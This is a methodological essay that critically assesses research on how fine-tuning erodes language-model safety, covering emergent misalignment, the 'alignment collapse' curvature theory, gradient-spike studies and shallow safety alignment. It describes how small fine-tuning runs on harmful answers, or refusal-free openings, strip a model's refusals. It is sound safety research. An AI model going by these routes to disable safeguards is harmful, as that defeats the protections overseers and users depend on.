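The claim that "fine-tuning erodes safety" often leaves unclear what is changing inside the model and what is changing it. If it means only that refusals become rarer, it explains nothing. It could also mean that many small updates gradually shrink the weights that produce refusals. That would be a mechanism, but the claim might be false, because those weights could be intact while something new overrides them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* goes some way towards replacing the metaphor with a mechanism, because it specifies a drift of the weights and a cause for it.

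The mechanism that Guo and colleagues call "routing" in their title has been partly specified. The idea is that the model still registers signs of harm, but they no longer lead to a refusal. The patching experiment locates this change in the late layers. A full explanation would also specify which components read the signs of harm, what they pass on, and how fine-tuning changed this process.

Discussions of emergent misalignment often suggest that training on insecure code gives the model a malicious character, or "persona". This explains the misalignment if "persona" refers to a single internal state that is active across the topics where the model gives malicious answers, and if removing that state makes those answers rarer on all of them. Separate changes for each topic would be evidence against this explanation. If "malicious persona" just means that the model gives malicious answers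 on many topics, it's another name for emergent misalignment.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver holds that a good explanation includes all the relevant components and nothing else. His criterion for relevance is mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if researchers can change the behaviour by intervening on the part and change the part by intervening on the behaviour.

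Brain scans show why both directions matter. Performing a mental task increases blood flow in the brain, but preventing that increase doesn't prevent the person from doing the task. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) recount in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that Craver uses this result to exclude blood flow from the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues warn about internal states that predict refusal without causing it, and these would fail the test in the same way.

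Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that nobody can carry out the second half of the test. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. In this movement, certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in them drops and their tissue collapses. Touching the plant changes the movement as a whole, which can't change unless something in the cells changes too. Since a whole doesn't cause its own parts, the touch must affect the movement and the cells by separate routes. This makes the touch "fat-handed" and breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention may affect the outcome only through its target. The same is true of every other cause of the movement, and of top-down interventions in general. If the criterion requires interventions that follow Woodward's rule, it therefore implies that no mechanism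 has any parts.

Baumgartner and Gebharter show that relaxing the rule to allow such interventions can make the theory consistent, with suitable changes, but the experiments then provide much weaker evidence. If touching the plant affects both the movement and the ions, their correlation might be due to the touch alone. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore also want evidence that researchers have repeatedly looked for causes of the movement that don't affect the cells and found none. That would support the claim that the cells are part of the movement, although the next experiment could always overturn it.

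Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters start a process and observe what happens along the way, rather than intervening on wholes. When someone taps a roundworm on the head, a touch-sensitive neuron fires and the worm backs up. The tap is the input, backing up is the output, and the experiments test whether the neuron lies on the causal path between them. The researcher silences the neuron and checks whether a tap still makes the worm back up, stimulates the neuron without a tap and checks whether the worm backs up, and taps the worm while recording from the neuron.

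They add that the neuron's activity has to match across these experiments. Overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm with a hair can't, so the neuron's death under extreme stimulation isn't evidence about the ordinary response to touch. The same condition applies to language models. Suppose an internal state takes values between 0 and 2 on normal requests, and a researcher makes the model comply by setting that state to 20. The result shows that the model complies at 20, but the state may have no role in compliance at its normal values.

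Passing all these tests is enough to show that a part belongs to the mechanism, but some parts that belong can fail them. A person with two kidneys can lose one without any change in how the body regulates its fluids, because the other takes over. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle is essential to riding, but stimulating the bracket doesn't make the bicycle go. A component of a language model could similarly have a backup, or provide a fixed structure that other components need.

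Baumgartner and Casini think this reply gives up too much. It reduces being part of a mechanism to lying on a causal path, so constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. The revised test also can't establish that something is not a part, which the original was supposed to do. The first complaint matters little for safety research, since a developer wants to know whether some state lies on the path from the request to the answer. The second is more serious. If disabling a component changes nothing, the component may still be part of the mechanism, because the model may have a backup.

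They also point out that tapping a worm changes the input to its behaviour, whereas changing the behaviour itself (which input leads to which output) would require something like rewiring its brain. Fine-tuning makes this second kind of change to a language model, and it may alter every weight. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning will therefore reveal many internal differences, most of which may be unrelated to refusal.

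### What sustains a behaviour and what produced it

In 1984, the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining an event. An etiological explanation describes the causes that led to it, and a constitutive explanation describes what happens within it. Craver and colleagues apply this distinction to the roundworm. An etiological explanation covers how the worm evolved and developed, and a constitutive explanation covers how its neurons and muscles make it move backward. For a language model, a developmental explanation specifies how training produced a behaviour, and a constitutive explanation specifies what sustains that behaviour in the finished model.

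A very simple hypothetical model computes a harm signal h for each request, where h is 1 if the request is harmful. The model refuses whenever w × h is greater than a threshold b. Before fine-tuning, w is 2 and b is 1, so the model refuses harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it complies with them. Researchers find that w has fallen to 0.5 while b is still 1, and when they set w back to 2, the model refuses again. This is good evidence for the constitutive explanation that the model complies because w is too small.

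At least two training histories could have lowered w this way. The fine-tuning data may have contained answers to harmful requests, whose gradients pushed w down. Or the data may have contained no harmful requests, so no example had a gradient on w, but the developer used weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights a little at every step. If weight decay shrinks w by 0.1% per step and doesn't change the threshold, w falls from 2 to 0.5 in about 1,386 steps. Resetting w has the same effect in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The difference matters because filtering out harmful examples would prevent only the first failure.

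Evidence about training leaves a similar uncertainty about the finished model. Suppose researchers fine-tune twice with identical settings, once with the harmful answers in the data and once with harmless ones in their place, and only the first model loses its refusals. The harmful answers caused the failure, but they could have done so by lowering w to 0.5 or by raising b to 3, and the model complies either way. A repair that sets w to 2 would work if training had lowered w but fail if it had raised b, since 2 is still below 3.

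The two kinds of explanation constrain each other. A developmental explanation has to end at the finished model's weights, so constitutive findings can rule out some training histories, though they can't identify the correct one. For example, if b has not changed, any account in which training raised the threshold is false.

### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

A debate in the philosophy of medicine bears on how much evidence to ask for. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) argues that the health sciences base causal claims on evidence of both mechanisms and probabilistic dependencies. The Russo–Williamson thesis is that establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that would account for the difference. This thesis conflicts with evidence-based medicine,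 which generally ranks clinical trial results well above reasoning about mechanisms.

*Etiological Explanations* surveys several critics of the thesis. It describes Broadbent's objection as concerning usefulness without a mechanism, and it credits Illari with separating the different things the thesis might mean. It matters, for instance, whether "mechanistic evidence" must come from a particular kind of study, such as laboratory work, or can be any evidence about a mechanism. Other critics would accept either mechanistic or difference-making evidence on its own. Fiorentino and Dammann (2015), in *Evidence, illness, and causation*, approach the thesis from epidemiology and prefer the term "exposure-outcome evidence" to "difference-making".

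To get difference-making evidence for a training claim, a researcher would change the supposed cause and retrain. To get evidence of mechanism, they would trace the steps from the training quantity to the weights, and from the weights to the behaviour. In the simple model above, they could record w at every step and calculate how much of its fall came from each token and how much from weight decay. With plain gradient descent, these contributions add up exactly to the total fall of 1.5.

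Such a record wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose it shows that the first few tokens account for 1.2 of the fall in w. Without them, w wouldn't necessarily have ended at 1.7, because removing their contributions changes the weights, which changes every later gradient. Other tokens might have pushed w down instead. Only another training run with those contributions removed can show where w would have ended.

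Retraining with less weight on the first tokens also doesn't settle whether the ordinary run lost its refusals through updates from those tokens, because the change can easily affect other parts of training. A record of w could help answer that question. Researchers can sometimes get both kinds of evidence from one experiment. If they freeze w during fine-tuning, and the model learns its task just as well and keeps its refusals, the run shows both that the change in w made a difference and that fine-tuning damaged refusals through w.

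The strong version of the thesis seems too demanding for fine-tuning. In epidemiology, knowing the mechanism often helps researchers rule out confounders that they can't remove by experiment. People who fine-tune models can usually run the experiment, and careful retraining can establish that a dataset causes a failure even if nobody knows how. Mixing safety examples into instruction data, as in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, is useful even when the mechanism is unknown. But in a training-dynamics explanation, the dataset or setting has its effect through a particular quantity, and confirming this requires evidence about the steps between the cause and the failure.

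### What researchers mean by "mechanistic"

Millière and Buckner apply the interventionist standard to the insides of language models. A common alternative is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read information off a model's internal states. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples. This might be possible with good enough equipment, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. A probe that detects harmful requests in a model that no longer refuses them would show that the information is still in the model's internal states, but not that the model ever used it to refuse.

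A study described as "mechanistic" may not meet this standard. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of the word in interpretability research. The narrow technical sense covers work that identifies causal mechanisms among a network's internal states. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's weights or activations, even a purely correlational one. The other two senses are cultural, with one referring to work by a specific research community and the other to all interpretability research.

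They trace the confusion to the term's history. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he worked on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. His approach then spread to language models, where another group of researchers had pursued similar aims for years. Some researchers now want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Even a celebrated finding does not meet this standard. Given "ABABA", certain attention heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the "B" after it, which helps the model predict "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to "B" leads the model to predict it.

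Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation mechanistic only if it is about the network itself, refers to things really present in it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. The slide rule is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to a person doing multiplication. This distinction is close to Craver's between how-possibly and how-actually models, with the advantage that researchers can check an explanation against every activation.

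These definitions cover how a finished network turns an input into an output, so they exclude explanations of how training produced the network. Such an explanation can still be mechanistic in the sense of Machamer and colleagues, with the initial weights and the data as its starting condition and the final weights as its end. But people may not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that their field depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. Even if that is true, training may have arrived at those algorithms through billions of small changes with no simpler description.

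## What can correlations between gradients, divergences and behaviour show?

Researchers studying alignment failure often measure a quantity during training, test how the model behaves and find that the two are correlated. Few studies trace every step from a gradient to a harmful answer. How strongly a correlation supports a training-dynamics explanation depends on what else could have produced the same data.

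### Identical answers, different gradients

Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset has an "educational" version with the same answers, but in which the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code, such as testing a security scanner. Fine-tuning on the original makes models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the educational version doesn't. Giordani (2025) used both datasets to investigate why in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Giordani hypothesises that insecure code erodes the model's safety training, so the tendencies it had before that training return.

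Giordani measured how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba, responded to both datasets before any fine-tuning on them. For 6,000 examples from each dataset, Giordani recorded the losses on the first 64 tokens of the answer. For 400 examples from each, Giordani computed the gradient for one of the model's last weight matrices, a vector with about 26 million entries. Giordani then calculated the cosine similarity between examples, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Examples from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or negatively related, in both losses and gradients.

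Giordani infers that the model picks up the intention behind a request, and that the two datasets would push its weights along different and possibly opposing paths. But before calculating the similarities, Giordani mean-centred the vectors, subtracting the average over both datasets from each one. This can make nearly parallel vectors point in opposite directions. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

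Some opposition between the datasets is therefore built into the calculation. If the average gradients of two equally large datasets are a and b, the overall average is (a + b)/2. Subtracting it leaves the datasets with averages of (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which are exact opposites however similar a and b were. The same would happen with two sets of harmless coding requests, one in British spelling and one in American, or with the two code datasets in a model that had never had safety training.

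The optimiser doesn't subtract this average. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient (10, 1) moves the weights by (−1, −0.1) and the gradient (10, −1) moves them by (−1, 0.1). Two training runs with these gradients would start out in almost the same direction. Only the uncentred similarities could show whether the real runs do too.

Centring the gradients is reasonable. It removes the part the two datasets share, which may be mostly about writing Python, and since only one dataset causes misalignment, the cause must lie in something they don't share. But showing that the remaining difference works against safety would require comparing it with the gradients of safety examples, and Giordani's comparison contains only the two code datasets.

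The difference may also have little to do with intention. Giordani describes the two kinds of prompt as comparable in length, but in the paper's first example the insecure prompt has 19 words and the educational one has 52. The educational prompts also state that the code will contain vulnerabilities. This should make the flawed lines more predictable, which changes the losses and gradients on those tokens even if the model does not distinguish good intentions from bad ones. A third set of prompts that state the flaws but give a malicious reason for them would help separate these explanations.

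In an appendix, Giordani calls the evidence from the gradient analysis circumstantial and accepts that structural differences between the datasets could be responsible. Giordani relies on other experiments for more causal evidence, but they are correlational too. In one, the misaligned model assigned harmful text about as much probability as the base model did, and much more than the instruction-tuned model did, but Giordani notes that the same was true of harmless text. On ordinary instructions and answers, the average log probability was −123.9 for the instruction-tuned model, −95.3 for the base model and −81.9 for the misaligned one. On toxic answers, the figures were −235.3, −171.2 and −164.7, in the same order. A model that had only become more likely to write in styles other than its own would produce the same pattern.

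The experiments lack a model fine-tuned on the educational version. That model stays aligned, so if its probabilities shifted in the same way, the shift couldn't explain the misalignment.

Another of Giordani's arguments relies on the sign of a similarity score, which is arbitrary. Giordani used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to study how instruction tuning changes the model's internal states. One direction for insecure code closely matched the main direction for toxic answers. When refusals replaced the toxic answers, the similarity became negative, which Giordani counts as further support. But the method can return either a direction or its exact opposite, so a strongly negative similarity means the same as a strongly positive one.

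### Spikes, turns and timing

Other researchers follow a single run and look for events in training that coincide with a change in behaviour. Almost everything in a run has a trend, which makes coincidences easy to find. Here are invented figures for five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
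| Misaligned answers | 2% | 6% | 15% | 19% | 28% |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.98. The number of training steps and the total electricity used would correlate with misalignment about as well, because they also rise steadily during training. The correlation between the changes from one checkpoint to the next is −0.95, because misalignment rose most slowly when divergence was rising fastest. Comparing changes removes a steady trend, as does comparing several runs at the same step.

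A sudden change is more persuasive evidence than a trend, because fewer things change suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes an example from Turner and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models with rank-1 LoRA, in which the adapter matrices A and B are single vectors whose direction is easy to follow. The models learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition appeared in both the weights and the behaviour.

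Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it in three phases, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the phases with risky and safe advice swapped. Both kinds of advice were answers to the same 6,000 questions. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight innocent questions, 50 times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and they counted coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned.

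Rao and colleagues found that about 40 safe examples made misaligned answers much rarer, and that the model then stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They don't establish why length mattered. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, and they may also teach the model a writing style that carries over to the test questions.

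Answer length may also have affected their gradient measurements. Gradient norms were lower during the safe phase, which they suggest may be because the model resists becoming misaligned. But if the measurements came from the original data, the norms could have been lower simply because the answers in that phase were longer. Training programs usually average the loss over tokens, and an average of many different gradients tends to have a smaller norm than a single gradient, because the differences partly cancel. If the gradients of the tokens had nothing in common, answers four times as long would have half the gradient norm.

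Rao and colleagues looked for sudden turns in the LoRA weights by subtracting the weights at each step from those five steps earlier and five steps later, then taking the cosine similarity of the two differences. This gives −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse. The measure spiked near step 200 of the first risky phase, as did the gradient norm, but the spike did not track misalignment. Later phases had many smaller peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

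This is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it may seem. The spike in the weights comes from runs with one rank-1 adapter (a LoRA addition to a single matrix), but Rao and colleagues compare it with misalignment rates from runs with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The two set-ups also had different learning rates, so there was no particular reason to expect their transitions at the same step. If the weights came from the original, unmatched data, the missing spike in the third phase doesn't count for much, because misalignment didn't return in that phase and there was no onset for a spike to mark. The study also used only one base model and mostly one dataset, although the researchers saw similar trends with bad medical advice. Its result about answer length is more convincing than its result about spikes.

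*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* also describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behaviour changes substantially later than the gradient norm peaks, and who treat the peak as an early warning. If they are right, the peak comes before the onset of misalignment. It could still help to cause the misalignment, but coming first doesn't show that it does.

The delay may partly reflect how researchers measure behaviour. With a cut-off like the one Rao and colleagues used, a model's typical score could fall from 90 to 35 without any answer counting as misaligned. The next small decline would look like a sudden transition. Plotting the average score, or the probability of particular harmful answers, would show whether behaviour had started to change at the peak.

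If a gradient spike coincides with misalignment in a single run, there could also be other explanations, such as the learning-rate schedule. Many developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training and then lower it, and a change in this schedule can affect both the gradients and how quickly the model learns bad behaviour. If the spike reflects something the model has learned, changing the schedule or the order of the data should change when the spike occurs, and the timing of misalignment should shift with it.

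### The fourth-power law

The mathematical account in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* goes beyond noticing that two things happen together. It gives a reason why harmless fine-tuning should damage safety, and it needs three conditions:

1. Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in weight space, and only weakly on the rest.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those sensitive directions.
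3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later gradients towards them.

A model with two weights shows how these conditions lead to the result. Suppose x affects only the new task and y affects only safety. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. The gradient is then (−1 − y, −x), which is (−1, 0) at the start, so training first increases x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is above 0, the second entry of the gradient is nonzero and y starts to increase. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2.

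The derivation assumes that the original model is already as safe as it can be, so a small move along y does little damage, and the damage grows with the square of the distance. If the damage is y²/2, then substituting t²/2 for y gives

damage = t⁴/8

Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large. For example, it rises from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2. In the general version, the leading term of the damage is γ²t⁴/8, where γ measures how strongly curvature pushes the weights in the sensitive directions. This growth could explain why safety seems to hold for a while and then collapse.

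However, the published proof doesn't establish the fourth-power law early in training, when the law is supposed to hold. The proof includes an error term that may be as large as a constant times t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is ten times t⁴. An extra assumption about the error might close this gap. The derivation also uses plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and Adam would follow a different path.

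The researchers tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
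| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected for damaging safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

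To predict these ratings, the researchers calculated an overlap score. It uses the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how much small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of the model's answers. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and confirmed that a few directions dominate it, as the first condition requires. The overlap score is dᵀFd, where d is the total change in the weights during fine-tuning, compressed to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix. The score is large if the weights moved far in directions that affect the probabilities of safe answers.

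When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones. The exception was the set of 100 instructions selected for damaging safety, which scored about the same as the benign data but raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. This is a difficulty for the theory, which is meant to explain why harmless-looking data can break safety. The other damaging datasets contain bad advice or openly harmful answers, so people could suspect them without a theory of curvature. The mathematics problems present a similar difficulty, since they scored low but made Qwen nearly as harmful as the bad advice did. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

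Even where the overlap score correlates with harmfulness, it does little to support the claim about curvature. The score depends only on where the weights ended up, so it cannot show whether curvature bent the path toward a sensitive direction or the first gradient already pointed in one. According to the paper's mathematics, half the score approximates the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on safe answers. The correlation therefore means that models whose safe answers have changed more tend to be less safe, which most explanations of the failure would predict.

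The score also depends on how far the weights moved. Doubling the weight change without altering its direction quadruples the score. If harmful data simply cause larger updates, perhaps because the original model assigns them lower probability, they will score higher even if their updates are no better aimed at safety. Dividing the score by the squared length of the weight change would separate direction from distance. The researchers present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but they can calculate it only after fine-tuning.

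The explanation depends mostly on the curvature term, which they did not measure. They suggest that this term may account for the score's failure with LoRA, but say that calculating it would take too much computing. This may be too pessimistic, because a researcher can estimate how curvature turns the gradient by computing the gradient, moving the weights a very small distance along it and computing the gradient again. In the two-weight example, the gradient at the start is (−1, 0). Moving 0.01 along it takes x to −0.01, where the gradient is (−1, 0.01). The change, divided by 0.01, is (0, 1), which is the push along y that the theory requires.

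So far, the theory explains only how curvature could erode safety, because the experiments don't show that it did in either model. They compare finished models, so they don't test whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The researchers also don't report whether the first gradients avoided the sensitive directions. Although they describe damage as inevitable under their conditions, two of the Llama models trained with LoRA had a final harmfulness score of 1.10, no higher than the original model's.

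### The history of sharpness

Researchers have much more experience with a related correlation, between a trained model's sharpness and how well it generalises. Sharpness is how much the model's loss rises when its weights change slightly. A model generalises well if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. A popular idea is that flatter models, whose loss rises less, generalise better.

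Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this idea by training more than 10,000 image classifiers and comparing over 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test accuracy. Their main set of models combined three values for each of seven settings, including learning rate, depth and batch size. They stopped training each model at about the same loss so that differences in loss wouldn't affect the results. Measures based on sharpness did best overall.

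Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by comparing pairs of models. The score is 1 if the model with the higher measure always has the larger generalization gap, −1 if it always has the smaller one, and near 0 if there is no relation. The best sharpness measure scored 0.48. But they warn that any of the settings could be a confounder. They imagine a measure that captures only a network's depth and is otherwise random. It would score 0.36 across all their models, but only 0.11 on average across comparisons between models that differ in a single setting.

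The best sharpness measure did better, averaging 0.52 in these narrower comparisons. It scored 0.76 when only the learning rate varied, but only 0.27 for width and 0.15 for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Even a score of 0.76 doesn't show that sharpness affects generalisation, because the learning rate could affect both.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) builds on this study and criticises its use of averages. A measure can do well on average while failing badly in some settings, and a true explanation shouldn't fail just because someone changes the batch size. In 1.6 million evaluations, none of the 24 measures was robust in every setting, though some were fairly reliable in most.

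Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied larger models and found that the relation often disappeared or reversed. They used adaptive sharpness, which corrects for many rescalings of the weights that don't change a model's behaviour. Among 200 image classifiers of a common type (ResNet-18), sharper models did worse within groups trained with the same data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. Across all 200 models, the correlation with test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For vision transformers, a newer type of network, the correlation reached −0.68, meaning that sharper models tended to do better.

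The learning rate explains some of these reversals. In experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, higher learning rates went with flatter models. When a network learns from scratch, a high learning rate can improve generalisation, so flatter models do better. But fine-tuning at a high learning rate can destroy useful features from earlier training, so flatter models may do worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers found this pattern among 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

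The same problem could arise with divergence and safety. A higher learning rate usually moves a model further from its starting point and may also damage its safeguards more. Divergence would then correlate with the damage across runs with different learning rates, even if two runs with the same divergence could differ greatly in safety. A study that pools such runs should at least report the correlation separately for each learning rate. Evidence about LoRA is particularly scarce. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have barely discussed even how sharpness relates to generalisation in LoRA.

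Intervening on sharpness is also difficult. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a measure that other researchers had penalised during training to test whether flatness causes generalisation. The measure includes the sum of the squared weights in a classifier's last layer. A two-class classifier with weights of 2 and 0 behaves identically to one with weights of 7 and 5, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the weights, but the sums of squares are 4 and 74. Penalising the measure can therefore push two models with the same behaviour in different directions, as Opazo confirmed in 45 paired tests.

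Subtracting the average weight solves the problem because it turns both pairs into 1 and −1. The subtraction is justified here because the average weight doesn't affect the classifier's behaviour. The shared part of Giordani's gradients, however, does affect how training changes the model.

### What a correlation is good for

A correlation can be useful for prediction even without a causal explanation. A developer who always fine-tunes the same model with similar settings could treat gradients that look like those of earlier failures as a warning and stop the run. The sharpness results suggest rechecking this warning after any change of model, learning rate or type of data. The warning may also stop working once developers act on it. If they clip gradients to keep the norm low, a low norm is no longer good evidence that the run is safe.

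Correlations also help researchers choose what to test by retraining, which takes far more computation than measuring. Jiang and colleagues could hardly have run careful interventions on 40 measures, but they could identify a few promising ones. Such a shortlist is less reliable when it rests on few independent cases. With three benign datasets and four damaging ones, a measure unrelated to safety has a 1 in 35 chance of ranking all the damaging ones higher. Someone who tried 40 such measures would expect about one to do this by chance, and a large model has many more layers and quantities to choose from. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the measure in advance and testing it on new datasets.

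A lack of correlation can refute a claim if the claim is specific enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned with the same data and settings but different seeds. On one test, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04. These measures of sharpness therefore didn't capture what made some copies so much worse than others.

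Sharpness may still matter when the correlation is missing. It may have been nearly constant across the runs, or it may have had two effects that cancelled out. Saphra's experiments on BERT illustrate how a real cause can fail to correlate with its effect. A missing correlation counts most against a claim that some quantity, such as gradient size, explains why certain runs lost their safeguards and others kept them.

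## How well tested is the claim that safety training reaches only the first few tokens?

Researchers have tested "shallow safety alignment" more thoroughly than most training-dynamics explanations, using experiments that change the training itself as well as correlations. Qi and colleagues gave this name to the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, so a little fine-tuning can undo it. Others had already noticed that alignment in general changes a model most at the start of an answer, but their paper made the idea central to the study of safety failures. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

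The idea combines a claim about the finished model with a claim about training, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. The first claim is that the model's opening words largely determine whether it refuses. The second is that fine-tuning breaks safety quickly because the gradients on those opening words are large.

### How much the opening words settle

Safety-trained models refuse in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then made the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, begin its answers with phrases like these. Without a set opening, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting with "I cannot" lowered the rate to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, the longer phrase lowered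 the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. These openings probably work because in ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

This is a clean intervention because the researchers set the opening words and did not change the weights. It shows that safety training could produce refusals by changing only the opening. To test whether it does, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers that another model had written. In both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence between the two versions was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So well into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continues much as the base model would.

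They also suggest why training would reach only the first few tokens. People who write training examples rarely write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings that a low score could discourage.

### Six steps of fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues studied how fine-tuning undoes refusals by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token position in the answers, they measured the loss, the gradient norm and the KL divergence between the model being fine-tuned and the original safety-trained model. The loss at position t is −ln p(token t), where p is the probability under the model being fine-tuned, given the request and the earlier tokens. The gradient norm is the length of that loss's gradient.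 The KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over every possible next token, where q is the original model's probability given the same request and earlier tokens.

They measured the loss and gradient norm on the training examples, and the divergence on the fine-tuned model's own answers to the 330 test requests. All three were highest over the first few tokens. Meanwhile, safety collapsed:

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
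|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |

GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success, so these figures leave out milder failures.

The peak in divergence doesn't show that large gradients were responsible, because it would be there whatever had caused the failure. The original model opens nearly all its answers with a refusal, and a model that complies has to open with something else. Suppose that, for a typical request, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.961 to 0.121, which is what remains after an attack success rate of 87.9%. The divergence over the opening words then has to be at least

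0.121 × ln(0.121/0.961) + 0.879 × ln(0.879/0.039) = 2.49

The peak in gradient norm adds little evidence beyond the peak in loss, as the example with *Sorry* and *Sure* showed. The low divergence later in the answer is more informative, since nothing guarantees it. It means that the original model would have continued in much the same way if given the same harmful opening. That is good evidence that the model's safety depended on the opening, but not evidence about what effect the size of the gradients had.

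### A constraint on the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues went on to change the training. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the sum of −ln p(token t) over an answer. They replaced each term with

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^(−β))

The ratio r is p(token t) divided by q(token t), so it measures how much more probable the training token has become since fine-tuning began. The constant β sets the strength of the constraint and can differ between positions.

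The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for that token multiplied by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start, the two models are identical, so r and w are both 1, and the factor 2/β makes the gradient the usual one. As the token becomes more probable, r rises and w falls, so the token has less influence on the model's weights. If a token has become ten times as probable, w is 0.89 for a β of 0.1, 0.48 for a β of 0.5, and 0.02 for a β of 2. The experiments used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others. Fine-tuning could therefore change the first five tokens only slightly but could change the rest almost freely.

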